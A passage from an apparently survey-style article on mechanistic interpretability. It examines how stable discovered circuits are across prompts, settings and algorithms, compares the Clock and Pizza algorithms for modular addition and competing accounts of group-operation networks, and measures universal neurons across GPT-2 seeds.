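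Méloux and colleagues then ran EAP-IG repeatedly on three models: GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and the instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model. They used IOI, greater-than and subject–verb agreement, and changed the prompts in three ways. The table gives the average Jaccard index between circuits (shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit) and the circuit error, which is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers:

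| Change to the prompts | Jaccard index | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 resamples of the same prompts, with replacement (bootstrap) | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New prompts from the same generator | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

For two circuits of equal size, an index of 0.561 means each contains about 72% of the other's edges. Circuits varied more in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small, and instruction tuning made little difference.

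Oddly, resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than writing new ones did. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts than to sampling noise. But new prompts also introduce sampling noise, and in theory two fresh samples should differ about as much as two bootstrap samples of the same size. The sets may have had different numbers of prompts, and the averages cover different tasks, since the paraphrasing test left out subject–verb agreement. So neither 0.56 nor 0.79 is a general noise level for EAP-IG.

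Changing the settings made a larger difference. The seven configurations compared on the instruction-tuned Llama model differed in how they estimated effects, averaged them or replaced activations. On greater-than, two of the resulting circuits shared only 3 of 35 edges, although each gave the same answer as the full model on about 80% of prompts. On IOI, two circuits shared only 1 of 14 edges. The IOI result is weaker evidence that a behaviour can have more than one good explanation, because those circuits had between 3 and 12 edges and all seven disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts.

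Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. Their own average is well below 0.8. They also note that some of the instability may come from small samples or the gradient approximation, so it doesn't prove that several circuits are equally valid.

### Changing the version of the task

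Researchers also have to decide which prompts count as examples of a task. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote 32 variants of four tasks: IOI, addition, completing a repeated sequence, and entity binding, where the model reads which item is in which box and then names the item in one of them. The variants kept the task but changed its complexity, syntax or subject matter, for example by mentioning three people instead of two.

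For each variant, they ran EAP-IG on 600 prompts, kept the top 5% of edges, and tested the circuit on 200 prompts from another variant. They scored faithfulness so that 1 means the circuit performs as well as the full model and 0 means it does no better than an empty circuit. A transfer failed if the circuit scored worse than the target variant's own circuit by more than a noise floor, which they estimated by resampling the test prompts. Across GPT-2 small, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 7 billion, they tested 136 pairs of variants:

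| Outcome | Pairs | Median Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| Both circuits work on the other variant | 43 | 0.54 |
| Only one does | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither does | 7 | 0.45 |

The overlap between two circuits poorly predicted whether they would transfer, since the first two groups had almost the same median overlap. The task mattered more, as all nine sequence-completion pairs transferred both ways but only 3 of 21 IOI pairs did. In one entity-binding test on Qwen, a circuit for questions about the first item in the list scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth item.

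Resampling the test prompts shows how uncertain a circuit's score is, but not how much the circuit would change if EAP-IG ran on a different 600 prompts. Some narrow failures may therefore be due to which prompts were used to find the circuit, though a drop from 0.93 to 0.27 is hard to explain that way.

Rai and colleagues also showed that a circuit can score high on faithfulness even if it mixes several mechanisms. In the Llama model, the addition circuit scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition. A circuit found using an equal mix of both kinds of prompt scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, and 98% of its edges were also in at least one of the separate circuits. If a single task such as IOI also involves several mechanisms, two research groups that mix sentence templates in different proportions could find different circuits in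 the same model without either making a mistake.

### Different edges, same computation

Low overlap between circuits may matter less if the circuits do the same thing. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this with a copying task, in which a model given "A B C D … A B C" should continue with "D". They built prompts from tokens in four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a control set that followed the tokens' natural frequencies. They drew three sets of prompts for each of these five conditions and searched for a circuit in each of five Pythia models with each set, which gave 75 circuits.

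ACDC finds a circuit by removing a model's edges one at a time and leaving out of the circuit those whose removal barely changes the output. If either of two edges is enough for the task, ACDC may keep one on some prompts and the other on slightly different prompts.

Circuits from different bands had different edges, and those for rare tokens were larger. But edges that ACDC selected for only one band also improved performance on the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core of edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers could also swap internal activations between bands without disrupting the computation. Repeated samples from a single band also produced different circuits that performed the same function. A smaller test on subject–verb agreement had similar results.

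Finding no difference is informative only if the method could have detected one. To check this, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two different rules depending on a cue, and confirmed that six of them used different components for each rule. Their method detected the difference in these models, but it could still have missed very small effects in the Pythia models, or differences in token positions or in features inside a component.

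How different two circuits appear also depends on how researchers test them. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of any component in the circuit, including edges the search rejected. Makou and colleagues found that this could raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. The extra edges can make up for whatever each circuit lacks, which makes differences between circuits hard to see.

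### Changing the settings and the algorithm

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reaches a less reassuring conclusion, based on one model and one task (GPT-2 small on IOI). To test whether two competent auditors would give regulators the same account of a system, Mahale ran circuit discovery with 15,840 combinations of settings from published code. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the study's performance rule. A fixed procedure then turned each circuit into a short statement about its size and the layers it mostly used.

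The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to a large circuit in the early layers (41.1% of circuits), and the next most common attributed it to a small circuit in the late layers (28.5%). The median Jaccard index between circuits was 0.04.

Differences in circuit size explain part of this. A third of the circuits had 10 edges, while the median had 200 and the largest had 10,000. A 10-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 200-edge one has an index of only 0.05 with it. When Mahale compared circuits of the same size and considered only which layers they used, the statements differed in 27.1% of pairs, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. So the circuits contained information about the model, but the settings often changed the conclusion.

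In Mahale's experiments, the seed selects the prompts. Using the same seed for both circuits in a pair lowered the disagreement by only 0.09 percentage points, whereas using the same evaluation metric lowered it to 59.4%. Prompt sampling may still affect the circuits, because the pairs with a common seed differed in other settings, which were enough to make most of them disagree. A direct test would compare runs that differ only in the seed.

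Mahale also disputes that such circuits are interchangeable. Their outputs agreed barely more than expected by chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This doesn't necessarily contradict Makou and colleagues, who varied only the prompts, whereas Mahale varied the discovery method. The outputs of his smallest circuits also disagreed more than average. It would be useful to repeat his test with only circuits that closely reproduce the model's behaviour.

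Choosing another algorithm can also change which components look important. Seth and colleagues ran six algorithms on the same IOI prompts and compared each one's 15 highest-scoring components with 15 heads from Wang and colleagues' circuit. The top 15 from EAP-IG included nine of those heads. The top 15 from contextual decomposition, which traces each component's contribution without using gradients, included none and were mostly feedforward blocks. Yet the full circuit from contextual decomposition recovered 89% of the behaviour when the other components received values from the corrupted prompt, and all of it when they were set to zero.

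### Reports of high stability

Seth and colleagues at the company Lexsi Labs built CircuitKIT, a software library for finding and testing circuits. They also used EAP-IG, but report much more stable circuits than Méloux and colleagues. The average Jaccard index over three seeds was between 0.80 and 0.92 on IOI and greater-than in six models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They drew a different random sample of prompts for each seed, so these runs are most like Méloux and colleagues' test with new prompts.

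CircuitKIT's index compares heads and feedforward blocks, not edges. Two circuits can use the same heads and blocks but connect them differently, in which case they agree perfectly on components but much less on edges.

Circuits that contain a larger share of a model's components also overlap more by chance. If two circuits each contain a random fraction p of all components, their expected Jaccard index is about p/(2 − p). Seth and colleagues report a Llama circuit with 371 of 528 components, for which the chance level would be about 0.54. Their GPT-2 circuit has 46 components, about 30% of the model's heads and feedforward blocks, and its chance level would be about 0.18. For the top 5% of edges in Rai and colleagues' study, it would be below 0.03. An index of 0.80 in one study can therefore show less agreement beyond chance than 0.55 in another.

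Anani and colleagues try to find circuits that stay stable when the dataset changes. Their method deletes a random part of the dataset, runs an ordinary discovery algorithm on what remains, and repeats this 1,000 times. It keeps only the components that appear in nearly every run. On IOI, EAP-IG needed 30% of GPT-2 small's edges to reach its best accuracy, while their method reached the same accuracy with 12.9%.

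The method also comes with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose someone changes r examples in the dataset, and each run deletes any given example with probability p. A run is unaffected if it deletes all r changed examples, which happens with probability pʳ, so the share of runs that select a component can change by at most 1 − pʳ. If the share was above a threshold τ, it stays above one half as long as

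r ≤ log(1.5 − τ) / log p.

For image classifiers, Anani and colleagues used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, settings that cover only one changed example. Their settings for GPT-2 small covered between 8 and 59 changed examples. To reach 59, they set p to 0.99 on a dataset of 100 prompts, so each run used only one prompt on average.

The proof establishes something weaker than the paper's claim that the certified circuit is provably unchanged within this limit. With p = 0.95 and τ = 0.9, changing nine prompts could lower the share of runs that select an edge from 90% to 53%. Most runs would still select the edge, but it would miss the 90% threshold, so certifying again on the edited dataset could leave it out.

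Anani and colleagues also report that certified circuits converge across random seeds. The seed can change which examples their method deletes, a step that EAP-IG alone doesn't have. New random deletions should make little difference, because with 1,000 runs the standard error of a component's share is at most 1.6 percentage points. But the original dataset stays the same, so high agreement across seeds would not be comparable with CircuitKIT's results on new samples of prompts. Their image experiments also compare neurons in vision models, which have a different chance level of agreement from edges in a language model.

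### The noise floor for comparing models

To compare models A and B, researchers can draw several independent sets of prompts and run the same discovery method, with the same settings, on both models for each set. They can then measure the overlap between pairs of runs on A, pairs of runs on B, and pairs with one run on each. If the average Jaccard index is 0.56 within each model and 0.52 between models, there is little evidence that the models differ. If the index between models is 0.20, the difference is much larger than discovery noise can easily explain.

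Comparing circuits from two models requires repeated runs on different sets of prompts, even if both models receive the same prompts in each run. EAP-IG returns the same circuit every time it is run on the same model and prompts, so any difference between the models would look meaningful, even if it involved borderline edges whose inclusion would change with another set of prompts.

Researchers can't reuse another study's noise floor (how much the discovered circuit varies between repeated runs on one model), because it depends on the model, the task, the circuit's size and whether they count edges or components. Matching heads between models by choosing the most similar pairs raises the similarity score even for unrelated circuits. Researchers should match heads the same way when they compare repeated runs on one model, so that matching raises both scores.

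If the difference between two circuits exceeds this floor, their edges differ, but the circuits can still do the same computation, as Makou and colleagues' results show. They recommend repeating the search and keeping only the edges that most runs select. Comparing only those edges would exclude many of the interchangeable ones, and researchers could then test whether the remaining components do the same job in each model.

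## What do small networks that can be fully analysed show about training seeds?

In a language model, researchers can only estimate how much of the difference between two circuits comes from the search that found them. Networks that do simple arithmetic are small enough to run on every possible input, and the mathematics of the task suggests which algorithms to look for. Most of this work concerns modular addition and its generalisations, but He and colleagues compared 30 networks on the parity task.

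### Adding numbers as angles

Modular addition wraps round like a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The networks memorised these pairs early on, but got nearly all the other pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

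Nanda and colleagues then worked out the algorithm from the weights:

1. The embedding turns each number n into the point (cos(wn), sin(wn)) on a circle. Here w = 2πk/p, where p is the modulus and the whole number k is the frequency. At frequency 1 the numbers go round the circle once in order, and at frequency 2 they go round twice.
2. The attention and feedforward layers add the angles of the inputs a and b, using cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching formula for the sine.
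3. The output layer gives each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.
4. The network does this at several frequencies and adds up the scores.

Take 5 + 4 = 2 modulo 7. At frequency 1, neighbouring numbers are 360/7 or about 51.4 degrees apart, so 5 sits at 257 degrees and 4 at 206. The angles add up to 463 degrees, which is 103 after subtracting a full turn, the position of 2. The candidates get these scores:

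| Frequencies | 2 (correct) | 1 or 3 | 0 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | −1.12 | −0.28 | 0.40 |

The right answer leads by only 0.38 with one frequency and by 1.60 with two. Any two frequencies give the same lead, so one network could use frequencies 1 and 2, another could use 2 and 3, and both would add equally well.

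### What changes with the seed

This is what Nanda and colleagues found when they trained four more networks from different seeds:

| Network | Frequencies |
|---|---|
| Main network | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

All five networks used the same algorithm. In each of the four new ones, removing the listed frequencies from the output made performance worse than chance, and removing everything else improved it.

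The networks share about as many frequencies as chance would predict. Each network has 56 possible frequencies, because k and 113 − k give the same pattern. The ten pairs of networks have three matches (31, 42 and 52), and random choices would give 2.8 on average.

When the modulus is prime, no frequency suits the task better than another. If we relabel every number n as 3n modulo 113, every correct sum stays correct, because 3a + 3b = 3(a + b), but a circle with frequency 3 now has frequency 1. A similar relabelling can turn any frequency into any other, so only the initial weights and the sample of training pairs can favour one.

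Relabelling can't explain all the differences, however, because the networks also used different numbers of frequencies. All five networks had finished memorising by about 1,400 passes, but they grokked at different times. Changing the training recipe affected the number of frequencies more than changing the seed did. Networks that generalised under dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, used five to nine frequencies.

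### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this algorithm the Clock and found a second one, the Pizza, that gives the same answers. The Pizza also places the numbers on circles but averages the two points instead of adding their angles.

On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 5 lies in the direction of 3, as does the midpoint between 2 and 4. The midpoint between 7 and 11 lies in the direction of 9, directly opposite. All three pairs add up to 6 modulo 12, and all three midpoints lie on the same line through the centre. A network can therefore find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is on. In symbols, the midpoint is

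cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The part in the second bracket gives the direction, which is half the angle of the sum. The network still has to double this angle, which it can do with the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t. ReLU units can easily compute the absolute values, since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The Clock instead multiplies values from the two inputs. Attention can do that because a head multiplies the content it copies by a weight that also depends on the inputs.

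The two algorithms score a candidate c differently:

- **Clock:** cos(w(a + b − c))
- **Pizza:** |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor makes the Pizza algorithm unreliable for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still get weak scores. Additional circles compensate, because numbers that are far apart on one circle may be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a Pizza network for addition modulo 59 to a single circle, it got only 32.8% of sums right, compared with 100% for the full network.

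The sizes of the scores distinguish the two algorithms, although accuracy doesn't. For each of the Pizza network's three main circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. Zhong and colleagues also measured how the scores respond to small changes in each input. In the Pizza network, the responses to the two inputs were nearly identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.99, compared with 0.33 in a Clock network.

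### What decides which algorithm a network learns

Zhong and colleagues trained many transformers with attention of varying strength. At strength 0, an attention head gives every position the same weight whatever the input, and at strength 1 it works normally. Networks with weak attention mostly learned the Pizza algorithm and those with strong attention mostly learned the Clock algorithm, with a sharp transition between them. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the Clock algorithm. Zhong and colleagues think this is because extra width helps the linear layers more than it helps attention.

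These experiments mainly show the effect of architecture, because attention strength differed from run to run. There is also some evidence that the seed matters. Zhong and colleagues got a Pizza network with a width of 1,024 and normal attention only "after several tries", so other runs with the same settings presumably turned out differently. The checkpoint can matter too. One network with normal attention showed a Pizza-like pattern early in training that later faded, so someone analysing an early checkpoint could have misidentified the finished network's algorithm.

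Most of the networks were not clear examples of either. Only 34.31% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect validation accuracy passed the test for circular embeddings, as did between 6% and 12% of networks with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for future work. But the test was strict and may have excluded some networks that do use circles, because it requires each principal component of the embedding to follow a single frequency, and principal component analysis can mix two circles of similar size.

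### One scheme behind both algorithms

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes the Clock and the Pizza as two implementations of one abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. By the exact theorem, you can identify any number from 0 to 14 from its remainders after dividing by 3 and by 5. For example, 11 is the only number in that range with remainders of 2 and 1.

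Each frequency provides a similar clue. In Nanda and colleagues' main network, frequency 14 hardly distinguishes answers that are 8 apart, because an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 out of 1. It therefore works roughly like a remainder after dividing by 8. Frequency 35 rules out that answer with a score of −0.990, but gives 0.961 to an answer that is wrong by 16. Frequency 52 gives this second answer −0.56. On this account, Clock and Pizza networks obtain the clues differently but combine them in the same way.

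*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) proposes a geometric version, in which networks with and without attention all approximate the same map from a torus (the surface of a doughnut) to a circle, and differ only in their intermediate steps. Each number being added is an angle on a circle, so two numbers specify a point on the torus. Their sum is a single angle, or a point on the circle.

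Part of this hypothesis is true almost by definition, because a network that represents both inputs and the answer as points on circles and adds correctly must compute this map. The stronger claim is that training leads to circles at all. Zhong and colleagues' networks contain lines and curves, which casts doubt on that claim. The remainder account is more informative than a statement about the overall map because it describes how different frequencies work together.

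### From addition to permutations

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) tested the universality hypothesis on a wider family of tasks in *A Toy Model of Universality*. They distinguished strong universality, in which the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways, from weak universality, in which the models share underlying principles but each implements them in a somewhat arbitrary way.

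Their tasks involved groups, which are sets of operations that can be combined and undone. One example is S₅, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Given two rearrangements a and b, the network has to predict ab, the result of applying b and then a. Chughtai and colleagues explained the networks using representations. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each operation so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). They proposed that a network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and gives each candidate c the score

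tr(ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)),

where c⁻¹ undoes c and tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If c = ab, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. In modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so Nanda and colleagues' algorithm is a special case in which each frequency is one representation.

Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on seven groups, with two architectures and four seeds each, and reported that this algorithm fitted all of them. But the representations the networks learned varied with the seed. In a separate set of 50 runs on S₅, the networks most often learned the one-dimensional "sign" representation, which records whether a rearrangement takes an odd or even number of swaps, and the four-dimensional "standard" one. They learned another four-dimensional representation and two five-dimensional ones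 less often, and never learned the six-dimensional one. Most networks used two representations, but some used more. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the evidence supported weak universality and counted against the strong form.

The choice of representation is random but not evenly weighted. In addition modulo a prime, all frequencies are equivalent, whereas the representations of S₅ differ in size and in how easily networks learn them. For example, networks consistently learned the sign representation first. Size doesn't fully explain the choice, since networks learned the standard representation more often than the other four-dimensional one, even though that one performs better for the same total size of weights.

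### Disagreement between analysts

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) recreated the setup with 128 networks trained on S₅ and 100 on S₆, the rearrangements of six objects, and reached a different conclusion. Its explanation uses cosets, which in the simplest case are sets of rearrangements that all send a certain object to the same position.

Suppose a neuron tests whether ab sends object 1 to position 5. If b sends object 1 to position m, then ab sends it to 5 only if a moves whatever is at m to 5. The neuron gives b one of the numbers −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, depending on m. It gives a the negative of the number for the position that a moves to 5. The two numbers sum to zero exactly when that position is m. If the sum is positive, the neuron fires, which rules out every answer that sends object 1 to position 5. Together, enough such neurons rule out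 all but one answer.

Over 99% of the neurons gave more uniform values within the cosets of some subgroup than across the whole group. Searching for the best of 156 subgroups of S₅ could make a random neuron look orderly, but for the vast majority of neurons the variation within cosets was less than a millionth of the total. Removing the neurons that didn't fit this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks.

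Much of the evidence for matrix multiplication also fits this explanation. Chughtai and colleagues recovered the standard representation's matrices almost exactly from a network's hidden units, but a network that uses cosets to compute the 25 facts of the form "ab sends object i to position j" also contains this representation, up to a change of coordinates. Those facts are the entries of a five-by-five matrix, and the standard representation is that matrix restricted to four of its five dimensions. Counting the objects that ab and c send to the same position also ranks the candidates in the same order as the matrix formula, because the count equals the trace for the standard representation plus 1.

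To test the coset explanation against the matrix multiplication one, Stander and colleagues replaced the networks' ReLU with an absolute value. A coset neuron should respond whenever its two numbers don't sum to zero, but a ReLU discards negative sums, while an absolute value makes them positive. Average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³ without retraining, as the coset explanation predicts. They argue that matrix multiplication gives no reason to expect this. They also found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except for the sign representation, where the matrices are single numbers.

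The setups were identical, so the disagreement came from the groups' analyses, and more seeds would not have settled it. Chughtai and colleagues had 50 runs on S₅, Stander and colleagues had 128, and each group found its own pattern throughout its runs.

The choice of explanation also affects how much networks trained from different seeds appear to differ. Stander and colleagues describe coset circuits for one subgroup that aligned with different representations in different runs. These runs appear to have learned different circuits when compared by representation, but the same circuit when compared by subgroup.

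In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) tried to reconcile the accounts with what they call a ρ-set circuit. A ρ-set is a finite set of vectors that the matrices of a representation only rearrange among themselves. If the matrices can move any vector in the set to any other, each vector corresponds to one coset of the subgroup that leaves a chosen vector in place. The same structure then contains both a representation and cosets. Wu and colleagues also checked their account with compact proofs, which use an explanation of a network to guarantee a minimum accuracy with less computation than testing every input. This is more demanding than showing that an explanation correlates with the network's activity.

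Modular multiplication caused similar confusion. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), earlier analyses had found that multiplication networks used all frequencies, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm than the one for addition. The paper attributes this to using the wrong Fourier transform, the tool that splits a pattern into frequencies. Modulo 7, every number except 0 is a power of 3. For example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, or 5. Multiplying the numbers is therefore the same as adding the exponents modulo 6. When analysed with a transform suited to these exponents, the networks used only a few frequencies, and their algorithm was again addition on a clock.

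### Choosing a level of description

Whether modular addition networks are universal depends on how finely we describe them:

| Description | Do separately trained networks agree? | What it tells us about a new network |
|---|---|---|
| It adds correctly | Yes, if training succeeded | Nothing about how it works |
| It uses circles at a few frequencies | Yes in Nanda and colleagues' successful runs with weight decay, but only about a third of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer networks passed their strict test | How to find the parts that matter |
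| It uses the Clock or the Pizza | Mostly depends on attention and width, and sometimes on the seed | Which sums it is least sure of |
| It uses certain frequencies | No more than chance across five seeds | Which parts to remove to disable it |

As with indirect object identification, a vague enough description fits every network that can do the task, so a claim of universality can fail only if the description is more specific. The claim about circles could have been false, because an equally accurate network could arrange its numbers along a line.

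A description should also help researchers predict the results of experiments on networks they haven't yet analysed. Nanda and colleagues' account did this for their four new seeds. They identified each network's frequencies by applying a Fourier transform to its weights, and found that removing these frequencies destroyed performance while removing the rest did not. The first network's frequencies would not have predicted these results, but the method for finding them worked on the new networks too. So weak universality can save researchers a lot of work, even though they still have to examine every network.

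Researchers should also choose the level of detail before they compare the networks. Otherwise they can stop at whichever level shows agreement, or keep adding detail until they find a difference. The right level depends on their purpose. Disabling addition in one network requires knowing its exact frequencies, while predicting which sums will fail first under noise requires knowing whether the network is a Clock or a Pizza.

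For arithmetic, researchers can take frequencies, representations and cosets from mathematics as candidate levels. No equivalent list exists for tasks like indirect object identification, so researchers have to invent the categories as well as find the circuit. Stander and colleagues report that they found it hard to be confident in their conclusions even though they had a small network, every possible input and well-studied mathematics.

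## Do language models that differ only in training seed use the same components?

The smallest components that researchers compare between language models are neurons, the hidden units of the feedforward blocks. GPT-2 small has 3,072 in each of its 12 layers. Each neuron computes one number per token, and the block applies a nonlinear function to each number separately. As a result, rotating the neurons usually changes the model's output, while reordering them does not, so comparing two models neuron by neuron is more reasonable than comparing individual coordinates of their residual streams.

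### Neurons with a counterpart in every seed

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, measured how many neurons have a close counterpart in models trained from other seeds. They ran Stanford's five GPT-2 medium models on the same 100 million tokens and compared one of them, model a, with the other four. For each neuron in model a, they took four steps:

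1. Correlate its activity with that of every neuron in model b, and keep the highest correlation.
2. Multiply the activations of each layer in model b by a random matrix, which blends the layer's neurons into artificial ones, and find the highest correlation with any of these blends.
3. Subtract the second correlation from the first.
4. Do the same for models c, d and e, and average the four differences.

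The result is the neuron's excess correlation:

ϱᵢ = (1/4) · Σₘ [maxⱼ ρ(i, j) − maxⱼ ρ(i, j̃)]

Here ρ is the correlation, m runs through the other four models, j through the neurons of model m, and j̃ through the random blends. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5.

The blends contain roughly the same information as the neurons they replace. If model b had learned the same information as model a but spread it over arbitrary directions, the real neurons would match no better than the blends, and the excess would be near zero. The measure tests whether the two models agree on individual neurons, which is a stronger claim than that they learned the same information. It is also strict, since a neuron that correlates at 0.65 with its counterpart and 0.2 with the best blend has an excess of 0.45 and doesn't count.

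In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) counted as universal, compared with 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may have fewer universal neurons, but they leave the question open. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia-160M is about as large as GPT-2 small.

A neuron with a good match in one seed usually had a good match in all of them. For the average neuron, the best match in the most similar model scored only 0.049 higher than the best match in the least similar one. For universal neurons, the gap was 0.105. Matching neurons also tended to be at similar depths.

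The method doesn't match neurons one-to-one, so several neurons in model a can share one counterpart. Many universal neurons looked like near-duplicates. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found 105 that respond to the start of a text. The seeds therefore share fewer distinct functions than there are universal neurons.

### What the universal neurons do

Gurnee and colleagues inspected many universal neurons by hand and then wrote several hundred automatic tests to sort them. Most of the clear cases belonged to a few families:

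| Family | What the neurons respond to or do | Where they are |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | Respond to one word or part of a word | Mostly the first two layers |
| Previous-token | Respond when the token before has some property, such as containing a comma | Most often layers 4 to 6 |
| Position | Respond to how far a token is from the start of the text | Layers 0 to 2 |
| Syntax | Respond to negation, plurals or verb forms | Spread through the network |
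| Semantic | Respond to a topic or context, such as places in Canada or medical text | Not tied to a layer |
| Prediction | Raise the probability of a related set of tokens, such as years | Increasingly common in the second half |
| Suppression | Lower the probability of such a set | Mostly the last layers |

The unigram family includes neurons for single letters, which respond most strongly to the letter itself and less to tokens that begin with it. For 18 of the 26 letters, at least one such neuron was universal.

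Universal neurons are inactive on most tokens and strongly active on a few, as expected of neurons that each represent a single property, while the activity of other neurons is close to a bell curve. Part of this difference may come from the measure. A blend of thousands of neurons will rarely track one rare property, so selective neurons have a low baseline and pass the threshold more easily.

Models trained from different seeds are much more alike in how many neurons of each kind they have than in their individual neurons. In all five GPT-2 medium models, prediction neurons become more common after about the middle layer, and suppression neurons abruptly outnumber them near the end. These counts include every neuron, even the 99% or so that aren't universal. A researcher could therefore use one model to predict roughly where another's suppression neurons will be, but usually couldn't find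 a match for a particular neuron.

Gurnee and colleagues also intervened on a few neurons. One neuron in the last layer of model a had unusually large weights but almost no direct effect on the scores of individual tokens. Fixing its activity at higher values made the residual stream larger, so the final normalisation step, which divides the stream by its overall size, shrank everything else in it. The model became less confident, but the ranking of tokens hardly changed. A neuron in the previous layer writes in nearly the opposite direction (cosine −0.886) and makes the model more confident. GPT-2 small has a similar pair. These experiments used one model of each size, so they don't show that every seed has such a pair. Gurnee and colleagues also found cases where raising the first neuron's activity made the model more confident, so the mechanism may be more complicated.

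Other neurons switch attention heads off. A head has to distribute all its attention over earlier tokens, and many heads put most of it on the first token when they are inactive. In the median head of GPT-2 medium, the first token contributes a vector 19.4 times smaller than the average for other tokens, so attending to it makes the head's output very small. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the contribution of one neuron in layer 4 from the input of a head in layer 5, the head attended less to the first token and its output grew.

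They conclude that individual neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does. The low share of universal neurons supports this, but it doesn't mean that networks trained from different seeds compute different things. Li, Yosinski and colleagues found in image classifiers that groups of neurons in two networks can span the same subspace even if no individual neurons match.

### Universal neurons during training

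Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the analysis on Stanford's five GPT-2 small models at three points in their 400,000 training steps. They used 5 million tokens and three thresholds. The table gives the percentage of neurons above each threshold:

| Training steps | Excess correlation above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
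| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

The threshold affects the share of neurons far more than the stage of training does. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 doubles the share, while tripling the number of training steps raises it by about a fifth. Gurnee and colleagues say that no threshold is principled, so their figure of "1 to 5% of neurons" depends on their cut-off as much as on the models. Their 4.16% is also not directly comparable with the 5.71% from Nandan and colleagues, who scored each pair of models separately instead of averaging over four.

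More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The figure stayed above 90% in the last two layers, while layers 3 to 5 were less stable.

Nandan and colleagues then set the output of all universal neurons to zero, which changed the models' predictions substantially. Removing non-universal neurons had very little effect. They say they removed all the non-universal neurons, which would be about 94% of the total. It is hard to believe that GPT-2 works almost normally without them, so they probably removed fewer.

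The first layer also accounts for a disproportionate part of the damage. Many universal neurons there respond to single words, and Gurnee and colleagues think they extend the model's word embeddings, on which every later layer depends. Universal neurons also have larger weights than others. A better control would remove non-universal neurons with equally large weights from the same layers, to test whether universality itself predicts importance.

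### Attention heads that look one token back

Neurons are numerous and often redundant, so the lack of a match for one of them may not mean much. Attention heads are fewer, and researchers can define some of them by a simple behaviour. Trott used the PolyPythias models to study heads that attend to the previous token, which induction heads rely on. He tested nine seeds at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, on ten English stories of about 1,000 words each. For a sentence of n tokens, he scored head h by

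R(h) = (1/(n − 1)) · Σᵢ A(i, i − 1),

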